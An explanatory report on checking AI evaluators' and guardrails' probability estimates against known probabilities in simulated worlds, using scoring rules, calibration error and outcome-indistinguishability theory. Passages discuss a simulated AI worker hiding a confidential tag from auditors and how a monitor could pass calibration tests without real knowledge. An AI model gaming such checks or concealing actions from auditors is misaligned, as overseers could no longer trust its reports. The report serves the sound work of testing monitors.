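# Testing an AI evaluator's probability estimates against known probabilities in simulated environments

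## What does it mean to test an evaluator's probabilities in a simulated environment?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps. Today it is usually a language model with access to tools such as a browser or a command line. An evaluator is a model or program that reads evidence about an agent or an interaction and reports the probability of a stated event, such as the agent finishing its task or its next action doing harm. People act on these probabilities, so it matters whether they are right, but a single outcome usually cannot show this. If an evaluator reports a 0.8 probability that an agent will finish its task and the agent fails, the estimate may still have been right, because an event with probability 0.8 fails to happen one time in five.

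A simulated environment is an artificial world whose designer writes the rules that generate outcomes. Those rules determine the correct probability of each outcome, so a tester can compare the evaluator's estimate with it.

### Where probabilities about agents are in use

Most recent work concerns task success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked language models before, during and after a coding task how likely it was that an agent built on the same model would succeed. The tasks were 100 software engineering problems from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Evaluators that reviewed finished patches greatly overestimated success. Those built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average probability of 73%, but 35% of the patches worked. Those built on Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 77%, but 22% worked.

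Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, wants such an estimate at every step of a long task, because whoever controls the agent must decide whether to trust its next action, abstain, or hand the task to a human. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, work from the record of a single finished run. They argue that an agent's average success rate is little help to someone judging one particular output. In their data, the agents solved about 73% of the selected problems from another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, but a user could not tell from that figure which quarter or so of the solutions to distrust.

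The literature has no settled name for this kind of system. King and colleagues use "confidence estimator", while *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) uses "assessor" for an external system that predicts another system's scores. In Hathidara's experiments, the same model is both the agent and its evaluator. This report uses "evaluator" for all of these.

In monitoring, a guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies this design, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes it for more capable systems. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead withholds an output when the predicted log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p))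 exceed the log-odds of harm under abstention by a set margin. All of these designs need the probability itself to be about right. With a threshold of 0.10, a guardrail that reports 0.05 for an action whose true probability of harm is 0.15 lets the action through, even if it ranks every action correctly from safest to most dangerous.

Auditors usually ask about past events. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated audit memos about an AI worker that may have hidden a confidential tag, a single letter, in a file name. The worker either hid the tag or didn't, but the memo doesn't settle which. Given one memo printed in the paper, the correct probability that the worker hid the tag is 0.765.

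### Terms

A *case* consists of the evidence the evaluator receives and the event it has to judge. The *realized outcome*, y, is 1 if the event occurred in one run and 0 if it did not. The probability the evaluator reports is q.

The *full state* is everything the simulator holds at the moment of the question, including facts the evaluator can't see, such as how good the agent is. The *visible evidence* is the part of the full state, or of the record of events so far, that the evaluator receives. The *full-state probability* is the probability of the event given the full state. When the simulator uses this probability to draw the outcome, it is also called the *generating probability*. The *ground-truth probability*, p, is the probability that the simulator's rules imply for the event given only the visible evidence. An evaluator that reports p has used all the information the evidence contains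 about the event. This makes p the natural standard to start from, though whether it is always the right one needs a separate argument.

The two probabilities can differ greatly. In the worlds that Dai and colleagues built, the full state determines the outcome, so the full-state probability is always 0 or 1. The 0.765 arises only because the memo omits part of the state, and many different full states would have produced the same memo, some with a hidden letter and some without.

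Outside simulations, nobody can look up p. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, call the "true distribution" of real data an ill-defined concept, but make an exception for simulations. By contrast, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, treat each outcome as a random draw from a true distribution and define the ideal forecaster as one who reports exactly that distribution. They concede that in practice the true distribution "remains hypothetical". To find out how the usual checks behave, they specified a true distribution themselves, drew 10,000 outcomes from it and compared an ideal forecaster with three flawed ones.

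Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a similar way. Their test world is a bandit, a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It has ten options, and any payoff above a certain threshold makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they knew the true probability of an explosion for every option. They could therefore check the guardrails' estimates for options where that probability was 0.5. Under the less cautious settings, these estimates were usually too low. Such a guardrail can seem fine on safe actions but underestimate the risk of dangerous ones, where the error does the most damage.

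### Calibration and scoring rules

Testers who don't know the true probability p can still use outcomes to check *calibration*, the agreement between reported probabilities and observed frequencies. If an evaluator is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases to which it gave 0.8 should turn out positive. However, calibration is a property of a large group of cases. Ferrer and Ramos point out that a system that always reports the overall base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any single case.

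They can also use a *proper scoring rule*. This is a score, computed from q and y, whose expected value (its average over many repetitions) is best when the evaluator reports the true probability. If no other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. The two in common use are

- Brier score = (q − y)²
- log loss = −[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The log loss looks more complicated than it is: it equals −ln q if the event occurred and −ln(1 − q) if it did not. Lower is better for both. The Brier score of a single case lies between 0 and 1, while the log loss has no upper limit, and an evaluator that reports 0 for an event which then occurs incurs an infinite one.

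The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring systems of the time encouraged forecasters to "hedge", or forecast something other than what they believed in order to score better. His formula adds the squared error for rain to the squared error for no rain, so it gives twice the score of the single-event version above. In his example of ten forecasts, where it rained three times, the forecaster scored 0.19 on this doubled scale, while a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42.

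The logarithmic score dates back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, according to *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their formulas have the opposite sign from those in most of the more recent literature, which counts lower scores as better (*Proper scoring rules for estimation*, 2025).

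It takes one line to see why the Brier score is proper. If the true probability is p, then y is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and the expected score of a report q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it vanishes when q = p. The second term is the *irreducible uncertainty*, which remains even for a perfect evaluator with the same visible evidence. Hathidara uses this identity with the sign reversed as a reward to train an agent to state its confidence.

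With some sensible-looking scores, reporting the true probability is not the best strategy. One example is the absolute error, |q − y|. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which falls as q rises whenever p is above one half. For an event with probability 0.54, the best report under absolute error is therefore 1. An evaluator tuned to this score would learn to round every estimate to 0 or 1.

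### The hand-off world

A small example makes the definitions concrete. Someone has given a task to an agent and, partway through, must decide whether to leave it there or hand it off to a human. An evaluator reads the transcript so far and reports the probability that the agent will succeed. The simulator follows these rules:

- The agent is reliable with probability 0.7 and unreliable with probability 0.3.
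- A reliable agent succeeds with probability 0.9, an unreliable one with probability 0.4.
- A warning sign, for instance a claim about a file that the agent never opened, appears in the transcript with probability 0.1 if the agent is reliable and 0.6 if it is unreliable.

Among agents of the same type, such as reliable agents, those that show the sign succeed just as often as those that do not. The sign helps predict success only because it is evidence of the agent's type.

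The full state includes the type, so the full-state probability of success is 0.9 or 0.4. The visible evidence is only whether the sign is there. Before looking at it, the probability of success is the average over the two types:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75.

Now suppose the sign is present. The first step is to find how often it appears at all. Reliable agents contribute 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and unreliable ones 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which makes 0.25 in total. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each type as its share of that total:

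P(reliable | sign) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28

P(unreliable | sign) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

The sign has turned a probable reliable agent into a probable unreliable one. The last step is to average the two success rates again with these new weights:

P(success | sign) = 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.252 + 0.288 = 0.54.

This step relies on the independence assumption. If the sign made failure more likely even among reliable agents, the 0.9 figure would no longer apply to the reliable agents that show it.

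Without the sign the calculation runs the same way. A clean transcript has probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 (the same number as the overall success rate, by coincidence). The agent is then reliable with probability 0.63 / 0.75 = 0.84, and

P(success | no sign) = 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.756 + 0.064 = 0.82.

Readers who prefer counts to conditional probabilities can picture 1,000 runs that match the rules exactly.

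| Agent | Transcript | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | No sign | 630 | 567 |
| Reliable | Sign | 70 | 63 |
| Unreliable | No sign | 120 | 48 |
| Unreliable | Sign | 180 | 72 |

The sign appears in 250 runs, of which 63 + 72 = 135 succeed, a success rate of 135/250 = 0.54. The other 750 runs contain 615 successes, a rate of 0.82. Dai and colleagues calculate their exact probabilities in a similar way. They add up the probabilities of all full states that fit the visible evidence, then find what share of that total belongs to states where the event occurs.

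Each agent in this world succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.4, depending on its type, and an evaluator that could see the type should give that number. An evaluator that can't see the type, but knows the rules and has noticed the sign, should answer 0.54. It can't work this out from the transcript alone. Either the designer states the rules, which makes the test one of probabilistic reasoning, or the evaluator has to learn them from examples. Dai and colleagues chose the second option. In their main comparison, the models received 25 sample memos with their outcomes but none of the underlying probabilities.

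An evaluator can be perfectly calibrated in this world while ignoring the transcript. If it always reports 0.75, it is calibrated because 75% of all runs succeed, but its estimate is 0.21 too high whenever the sign is present and 0.07 too low whenever it is absent.

### One report, two tests

In a single case where the sign is present, a tester can compare the report with the ground-truth probability, 0.54, or run the simulation once to the end (a *rollout*) and score the report against the outcome, 1 or 0. The table compares the two tests for three possible reports.

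| Report | Distance from 0.54 | Brier score if the run succeeds | Brier score if it fails | Log loss if the run succeeds | Log loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.292 | 0.616 | 0.777 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.303 |

Each report's distance from 0.54 is the same whether the agent succeeds or fails, but its Brier score depends on the outcome. If the agent succeeds, which it does in 54% of such cases, the report of 0.90 gets the best score in the table and the correct report gets the worst. If the agent fails, the order reverses. Over many cases with the sign, the average Brier scores approach about 0.248, 0.293 and 0.378, and the correct report scores best, as a proper scoring rule ensures. Comparing the reports with 0.54 gives that ranking from the first case.

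## Why is scoring against realized outcomes not enough?

A tester can rank evaluators without knowing the true probabilities, given a proper scoring rule and enough outcomes. A few hundred outcomes are enough when the errors are large, but errors of two or three percentage points can require more than ten thousand. Checking calibration instead doesn't solve this problem. A body of theory also describes what a tester can't learn from outcomes, however many they collect.

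### What an outcome score measures

The expected Brier score of a report q is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown above: the evaluator's own error plus the irreducible uncertainty. The same split holds for averages over many cases. For a single outcome y, the score has three terms:

(q − y)² = (q − p)² + 2(q − p)(p − y) + (p − y)²

The middle term averages zero and the last averages p(1 − p).

In the hand-off world, a quarter of the transcripts show the warning sign and have p = 0.54, and the rest have p = 0.82. A perfect evaluator has no error of its own, so its expected Brier score is all irreducible uncertainty:

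0.25 × 0.54 × 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.0621 + 0.1107 = 0.1728.

The evaluator that always reports 0.75, and so is off by 0.21 with the sign and 0.07 without it, scores

0.1728 + 0.25 × 0.21² + 0.75 × 0.07² = 0.1728 + 0.0147 = 0.1875.

About 92% of the constant evaluator's score is uncertainty that no evaluator could have removed. A tester who has only outcomes sees the total score and can't separate that uncertainty from the evaluator's avoidable error. If the transcript carried no information, 0.75 would be the right answer every time and a perfect evaluator would also score 0.1875, so the score alone doesn't show whether an evaluator is ignoring evidence or has none to use.

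For the same reason, scores from different sets of cases are hard to compare. The perfect evaluator averages 0.2484 on transcripts with the sign and 0.1476 on clean ones, though its probability estimates are exactly right on both.

### How many outcomes a comparison takes

The usual remedy is a paired comparison, in which the tester scores two evaluators on the same outcomes and averages the difference. The term (p − y)² is then the same for both and cancels. If one evaluator is perfect and the other reports q, the difference in a single case is

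(q − p)² + 2(q − p)(p − y).

The tester wants to detect the first term. The second is noise from the outcome, with a standard deviation of 2|q − p|√(p(1 − p)). Halving the evaluator's error divides the first term by four but the noise only by two, so the tester needs four times as many cases to detect the smaller error.

For the constant evaluator against the perfect one, the difference can take four values.

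| Transcript | Outcome | Probability | Constant's score minus perfect evaluator's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Success | 0.135 | −0.149 |
| Sign | Failure | 0.115 | +0.271 |
| No sign | Success | 0.615 | +0.030 |
| No sign | Failure | 0.135 | −0.110 |

The average is 0.0147 and the variance is 0.0134. By convention, a test should have 5% significance (it declares a difference in only 5% of the trials where none exists) and 80% power (it detects a real one in 80% of trials). The standard approximation for the number of cases, with a two-sided test, is

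n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / mean² ≈ 7.85 × 0.0134 / 0.0147² ≈ 490.

That calculation is for an evaluator that ignores the transcript. Suppose instead that an evaluator reads it well but reports 0.80 instead of 0.82 for clean transcripts and 0.57 instead of 0.54 for those with the sign. The average difference falls to 0.000525 and the variance to 0.000401, so the tester needs about 11,400 cases.

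Pairing already reduces the requirement to 490 shared cases. If the tester scored the constant and the perfect evaluator on separate sets of cases, each would need about 3,400.

Tests of agents are often much smaller than this. Kaddour and colleagues, for example, used 100 coding tasks. In a test of 100 runs of the hand-off world, the constant evaluator would score better than the perfect one roughly one time in ten, and the evaluator with the small errors would do so about four times in ten.

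When all cases have the same p and the evaluator always gives the same q, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 31.4 × p(1 − p)/(q − p)². This version is useful for rare harms. For example, if a guardrail reports half the true risk, 0.01 instead of 0.02, it would take over 6,000 actions to show that it does worse than one that reports the true risk. About 120 of those actions would be harmful, and few testers would want to collect such outcomes outside a simulation.

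With known probabilities, one transcript with the sign and one without are enough to reveal either evaluator's errors, provided that the evaluator gives the same report for every transcript of the same kind. A language model's report may shift with the wording, so a practical test still needs a fair number of cases to average out this inconsistency, though not to average out the agent's luck. Where the designer can't calculate p, they can estimate it by averaging the outcomes of many runs from the same state.

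### Calibration error is no shortcut

Many testers report a calibration error instead of a score. To compute the most common version, the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts cases into bins by reported probability and finds the absolute gap between the average report and the observed frequency in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

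With unlimited data, the constant evaluator and the perfect evaluator both have an ECE of zero. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

With limited data, the ECE is also biased upward. Suppose an evaluator is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds m cases with probability p. The observed frequency will still differ from p by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/m). The ECE uses the absolute values of these differences, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. The expected gap in the bin is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, since the average absolute value of a standard normal variable is about 0.8.

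For the perfect evaluator and 100 runs of the hand-off world, the bins hold about 25 and 75 cases and the expected gaps are 0.080 and 0.035. The expected ECE is

0.25 × 0.080 + 0.75 × 0.035 ≈ 0.046.

The constant evaluator puts all 100 cases into one bin, which reduces the effect of chance, so its expected ECE is about 0.035. In a test of this size, the evaluator that ignores the evidence will therefore look better calibrated, on average, than the perfect one.

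Finer bins increase the bias in expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated evaluator spreads its reports evenly between 0 and 1, its measured ECE on 100 cases in ten bins will average about 0.10, even though its true ECE is 0. Quadrupling the number of cases only halves the bias, and merging bins can hide real errors because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out. Some estimators are designed to correct the bias, and exact probabilities make it possible to check them, as Dai and colleagues did with *ProbabilityBench*.

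### An experiment with face images

If the argument so far is right, the Brier score should track an evaluator's true error in a reasonably large test, and calibration error should not. Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022) tested this with image models in *Deep Probability Estimation*. They took photographs of faces from a public dataset that records each person's age, and invented a disease whose risk depends only on age. They calculated each person's risk and used it to draw at random whether that person fell ill. They then trained the models on the images and the yes-or-no outcomes, without giving them the probabilities.

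The five rules for the risk imitate different kinds of real problem. Here z is age in years, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

| Scenario | Risk | At age 25 | At age 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | z/100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid | σ(25(z/100 − 0.29)) | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Skewed | z/250 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Centered | z/300 + 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Discrete | 0.1, plus 0.2 for each of the ages 20, 40, 60 and 80 exceeded | 0.30 | 0.50 |

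A face doesn't reveal a person's exact age, so even an ideal model would show some error against these probabilities.

Liu and colleagues compared the usual outcome-based metrics with the mean squared error against the true risk. The Brier score correlated strongly with this error. The correlation was not strong for ECE, for two other calibration metrics (the largest gap in any bin, and a version that avoids bins), or for the area under the ROC curve, which measures only how well a model ranks cases.

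Some of Liu and colleagues' results for the linear scenario, on 2,329 test images, show why scoring against realized outcomes is not enough. The reference model trained on fresh random outcomes in every pass through the data. The other rows show methods for getting better probabilities from a fixed set of outcomes: CaPE, their proposed method; Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to a trained model's outputs; focal loss, a training objective that discourages extreme probabilities; and stopping training early.

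| Method | Squared error against true risk | Brier score | Brier score minus true error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0114 | 0.1897 | 0.1783 | 0.041 |
| CaPE (kernel version) | 0.0174 | 0.1971 | 0.1797 | 0.046 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0248 | 0.2018 | 0.1770 | 0.043 |
| Focal loss | 0.0413 | 0.2199 | 0.1786 | 0.053 |
| Early stopping only | 0.0421 | 0.2182 | 0.1761 | 0.123 |

The fourth column is the irreducible uncertainty from the decomposition. It should be nearly the same for every method, and it stays between 0.176 and 0.180 across all twelve that the paper lists for this scenario. Ranking the twelve by Brier score gives the same order as ranking them by true error, except that two pairs of neighbours swap places.

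The ECE column is much less informative. Platt scaling has a slightly lower ECE than CaPE, although its true error is over 40% larger. Focal loss has about the same true error as early stopping alone, but less than half the ECE. This is partly due to the bias described above. With 15 bins, the number Liu and colleagues used for their real datasets, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.027 by chance alone on a test set of this size.

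The Brier score also has limits in the skewed scenario, where the methods differ less. One method, which adds a penalty for miscalibration during training, ranks fourth by Brier score but ninth by true error. The estimated uncertainty in the Brier scores is around ±0.005, larger than most of the differences between methods. The estimated uncertainty in the true errors, on the same images, is at most ±0.0003.

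Liu and colleagues then used the Brier score to evaluate predictions of rain, cancer survival and car crashes, for which the true probabilities are unknown. Using a simulation to choose the metric for such real data is sensible, but it doesn't add outcomes to a small test set. On cancer survival, CaPE beat Platt scaling by 0.0015 on 158 slides. Confirming a gap of that size would take roughly 5,000 slides, even if CaPE were perfect.

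Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues (2020) also turned to synthetic data in *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets*, because of the problems small datasets cause. They worried that a method might improve its score by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1 without making them more accurate. A proper score prevents this on average, but it can still happen by chance in a small test. They drew 100 points from each of two classes with known normal distributions, computed the true probabilities from the ratio of the densities, and measured each method's error against those probabilities.

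### What a tester can detect from outcomes

In the hand-off world, a tester can detect that the constant evaluator ignores the warning sign with fewer runs than a comparison of average scores needs, but only if the tester thinks to check the sign. The test is whether 75% of the runs that show the sign succeed. About 37 such runs are enough to detect that the real rate is 54%. Collecting them takes about 150 runs overall, compared with 490 for the comparison of scores.

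Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turn this idea into a definition. Nature, their name for whatever process produces the real outcomes, assigns each case a probability p* and draws an outcome from it. The evaluator's report p̃ defines an imitation: draw an outcome with probability p̃ instead. A *distinguisher* is an algorithm that receives a case with an outcome, real or imitated, and answers 1 or 0. The evaluator is outcome indistinguishable, for a given set of distinguishers and a tolerance ε, if every distinguisher A in the set satisfies

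|P(A answers 1 on real outcomes) − P(A answers 1 on imitated outcomes)| ≤ ε.

Whether a test detects the constant evaluator's error in the hand-off world depends on the set of distinguishers. A distinguisher that outputs 1 whenever the run succeeds will output 1 with probability 0.75 on both real and imitated outcomes, so it detects no difference. One that outputs 1 only when the run succeeds *and* the sign is present will output 1 with probability 0.25 × 0.54 = 0.135 on real outcomes and 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 on imitated ones, and this difference of 0.0525 reveals the evaluator's error.

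Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access, with the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival:

- The board receives only patients' files and outcomes.
- It also receives the program's prediction for each of those patients.
- It may query the program about any patient, including invented ones.
- It may read the program's code.

At the level where the board has the predictions, the definition is essentially equivalent to *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within every group in some large collection of groups. The constant evaluator is calibrated overall but fails if the collection includes the group of transcripts with the sign. For auditors who can query the program, Dwork and colleagues prove that satisfying even simple distinguishers can require much more computation, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. They take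 this as a reason to give auditors query access, which anyone testing an AI evaluator in a simulator usually already has.

Passing every distinguisher in a set doesn't guarantee that the reports are close to the true probabilities. Suppose that Nature assigns probability 1 to half of the cases and 0 to the rest, in a pattern that no efficient algorithm can detect. An evaluator that always reports 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 on every case, but no efficient distinguisher can show it. Passing guarantees accuracy only if the set contains every possible distinguisher. The largest difference that any of them finds then equals the mean absolute error against the true probabilities, as Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) note in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*. For a constant evaluator that is wrong by 0.21 on a quarter of the cases and by 0.07 on the rest, this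 error is 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.75 × 0.07 = 0.105. A tester who knows p can calculate the error directly, without searching for the distinguisher that achieves it.

Hu and colleagues also point out that the tester can aim a limited set at the errors that matter. In their example of a self-driving car, failing to recognise leaves on the road is much less serious than failing to recognise a parked vehicle, yet a small average error can still consist entirely of missed vehicles.

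### Passing a test without knowing anything

Dwork and colleagues assume that the evaluator judges cases drawn from a fixed distribution. Earlier researchers studied a forecaster who makes one prediction at a time, learns the outcome, and can adapt the next prediction to it. This forecaster may know nothing about the events and only want to pass the test.

A forecaster can easily pass a weak enough test without knowing the probabilities. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a tester who checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes and says 0.5 when the total is zero, 1 when it is negative and 0 when it is positive. After the first outcome, the total is always either −0.5 or +0.5. After 100 events, the average forecast is therefore within 0.005 of the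 observed frequency, whatever the outcomes were.

Calibration is a stricter requirement, because forecasts must match frequencies at each probability level. But Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing can also meet it by randomizing. Without randomization the strategy can fail, because if rain falls exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, for example, every forecast is badly wrong.

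*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof that a forecaster who randomizes can keep calibration error small over a long run, whatever the sequence of outcomes. The proof treats the test as a game in which the forecaster wants a low calibration error and Nature wants a high one. If Nature has to announce its strategy (which may itself be random) first, the forecaster can compute the probability of rain for each day and report it, rounded to one of a fixed list of values. These forecasts are correct apart from the rounding, so over a long run their calibration error will be small. By the minimax theorem, the order of announcement makes no difference in a finite game of this kind if both sides can randomize. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that does just as well without any announcement from Nature.

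The proof hardly uses the details of calibration, and Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, generalised it to other tests. If a test ends after a finite number of outcomes and passes correct forecasts with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the data, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can also pass it. Some random strategy passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to tests without a deadline, with an arbitrarily small reduction in the probability of passing.

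These are strong results, but they rest on several assumptions:

- The tester uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made so far.
- The test must pass correct forecasts for every possible process, because the tester doesn't know what kind of process it is.
- The forecaster knows the test and can randomize. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, according to the 2011 survey, since the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of tests.
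- The forecaster can adapt each forecast to earlier outcomes.

Most tests of AI evaluators don't fit these assumptions. An evaluator that judges a batch of unrelated transcripts gets no feedback between them, so it can't keep a running total. The tester may also know something about the process. Olszewski and Sandroni remark that if the outcomes were independent draws from one distribution, the tester could infer the process almost perfectly from the data, without the expert. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate when the process is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes carries no information.

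The results seem more relevant to a monitor that learns whether each action did harm before it judges the next. A good calibration record would then be weak evidence that the monitor understands the actions. Even without trying to deceive anyone, it could achieve a similar record by continually adjusting its reports to match how often recent actions did harm.

Even in the sequential setting, some tests are hard for an ignorant forecaster to pass. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs one that rarely rejects the true process and that no ignorant forecaster can reliably pass. Their 2008 result implies that any such test must use the forecaster's predictions for situations that haven't yet arisen. A weather forecaster rarely provides these, but a tester can often get them from a program by querying it on hypothetical histories. Fortnow and Vohra's *The Complexity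 of Forecast Testing* (2009) describes a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving computationally hard problems.

Known probabilities remove the need for the first assumption. The forecaster who says 0 or 1 to balance a running total can match the hand-off world's success rate almost exactly, but whenever the sign is present, each forecast differs from the known probability by 0.54 or 0.46.

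### When outcomes are enough

These theorems concern pass-or-fail tests of a single forecaster. They don't show that an ignorant forecaster can match an informed one on a proper score. If two forecasters face the same events and one reports the true probabilities, the other's expected Brier score is worse by exactly the mean squared difference between its forecasts and the true probabilities, even if it adapts to past outcomes. Proper scores therefore rank evaluators correctly in the long run, and in practice a fairly small number of events may be enough. Kaddour and colleagues found a gap between 73% predicted and 35% actual success. That is many times the standard error, which is about five percentage points with 100 tasks, so the overconfidence of those evaluators is clear without a simulator.

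Ferrer and Ramos give a further reason to trust proper scores. A proper score can be read as the loss from decisions based on the reported probabilities, so a lower expected score means better decisions. If two evaluators are so similar that it takes 11,400 outcomes to tell them apart, choosing the wrong one may therefore do little harm. This argument is good for ordinary decisions, such as whether to hand off a coding task, but weaker for rare and severe harms, where the Brier score differs little between a risk of 1% and one of 2% even though the decision may depend on that difference.

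Scoring against outcomes also doesn't require a simulator, so testers can use the agents and tasks they care about. A probability computed from a simulator's rules is correct only for that simulator. Five hundred outcomes from real coding tasks are direct evidence of how an evaluator will perform on similar tasks, while exact probabilities from the hand-off world are evidence of this only if the evaluator makes the same kinds of error in both settings.

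## Which probability counts as the ground truth?

A probability is defined for a particular event, given particular information. A tester who finds that an evaluator's estimate was 0.1 too high has chosen both, perhaps without noticing. In most tests of an evaluator, the event should be something the simulator can record as having happened or not, and the information should be the evidence the evaluator had when it was asked. A tester who chooses a different event or different information is measuring something else. Some numbers that look like probabilities, such as an interaction "quality" of 0.7, don't yet refer to any event.

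### One case, several probabilities

Suppose an unreliable agent in the hand-off world produces a transcript with the warning sign. The full-state probability of success is 0.40 and the ground-truth probability is 0.54. Both numbers are correct, but if the evaluator reports 0.54 and a tester compares that with 0.40, the tester will find an error of 0.14 even though the evaluator reasoned perfectly.

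More than two probabilities can be candidates for the ground truth. Dai and colleagues give a probability of 0.765 for an audit memo in which the auditor knows that the confidential tag is one of the eight letters from a to h. The file name has an h where a worker would have hidden the tag. The paper's simulated worlds come in versions that hide more or less information, so the same file name can appear with other evidence.

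| What the auditor knows | Probability that the worker hid the tag |
|---|---|
| Nothing about this file | 0.5 |
| The file name, and that the tag is one of eight letters including h | 0.765 |
| The file name, and that the tag is one of four letters including h | 0.867 |
| The file name, and that the tag is h | 0.963 |
| The full state | 0 or 1 |

Even an exact match leaves some doubt, because the h could be there by accident.

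The last row shows a problem with full-state probabilities. When they are always 0 or 1, comparing reports with them is the same as scoring against realized outcomes. They are also always 0 or 1 in any computer simulation whose state includes the random-number generator, because the seed (the number that starts the generator) then determines the rest of the run. A full-state probability can be strictly between 0 and 1 only if the designer leaves some of the randomness out of the state. In the hand-off world, the state contains the agent's type but not the random draw that decides whether the task succeeds.

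Some benchmarks deliberately vary the information available to the predictor. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests predictions about simulated worlds of competing civilizations, either from a global view or from a single civilization's view. A question about a rival's treasury can have different ground-truth probabilities in the two views, even though the world and the answer are the same.

### How hidden information adds to the error

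Let f be the full-state probability. The squared error of a report q then splits into three parts, on average over cases:

E[(q − y)²] = E[(q − p)²] + E[(p − f)²] + E[f(1 − f)].

The first part is the evaluator's error. The second comes from facts in the simulator that the evaluator can't see, and the third is the randomness that remains even when the full state is known. The cross terms vanish because f averages to p among cases with the same evidence, and y averages to f among cases with the same full state. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a general version for every proper scoring rule and any sequence of information levels where each level includes the one before it.

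In the hand-off world, the contribution of luck is

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.063 + 0.072 = 0.135.

The contribution of hidden information follows from the four kinds of run.

| Agent | Transcript | Share of runs | p | f | (p − f)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | No sign | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.0064 |
| Reliable | Sign | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.1296 |
| Unreliable | No sign | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.1764 |
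| Unreliable | Sign | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.0196 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the share of runs, is 0.0378. More than half of it comes from unreliable agents with clean transcripts, although they make up only 12% of runs. Adding the 0.135 from luck gives 0.1728, the perfect evaluator's expected Brier score from earlier. A tester who used full-state probabilities as the standard would measure a mean squared error of 0.0378 for this evaluator, or a typical error of about 0.19.

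The next table adds the constant evaluator, the one with small errors, and a new evaluator that guesses the more likely type and reports that type's success rate.

| Evaluator | Report with sign / without | Squared error against p | Squared error against f | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.54 / 0.82 | 0 | 0.0378 | 0.1728 |
| Slightly off | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.0005 | 0.0383 | 0.1733 |
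| Guesses the type | 0.40 / 0.90 | 0.0097 | 0.0475 | 0.1825 |
| Constant | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.0147 | 0.0525 | 0.1875 |

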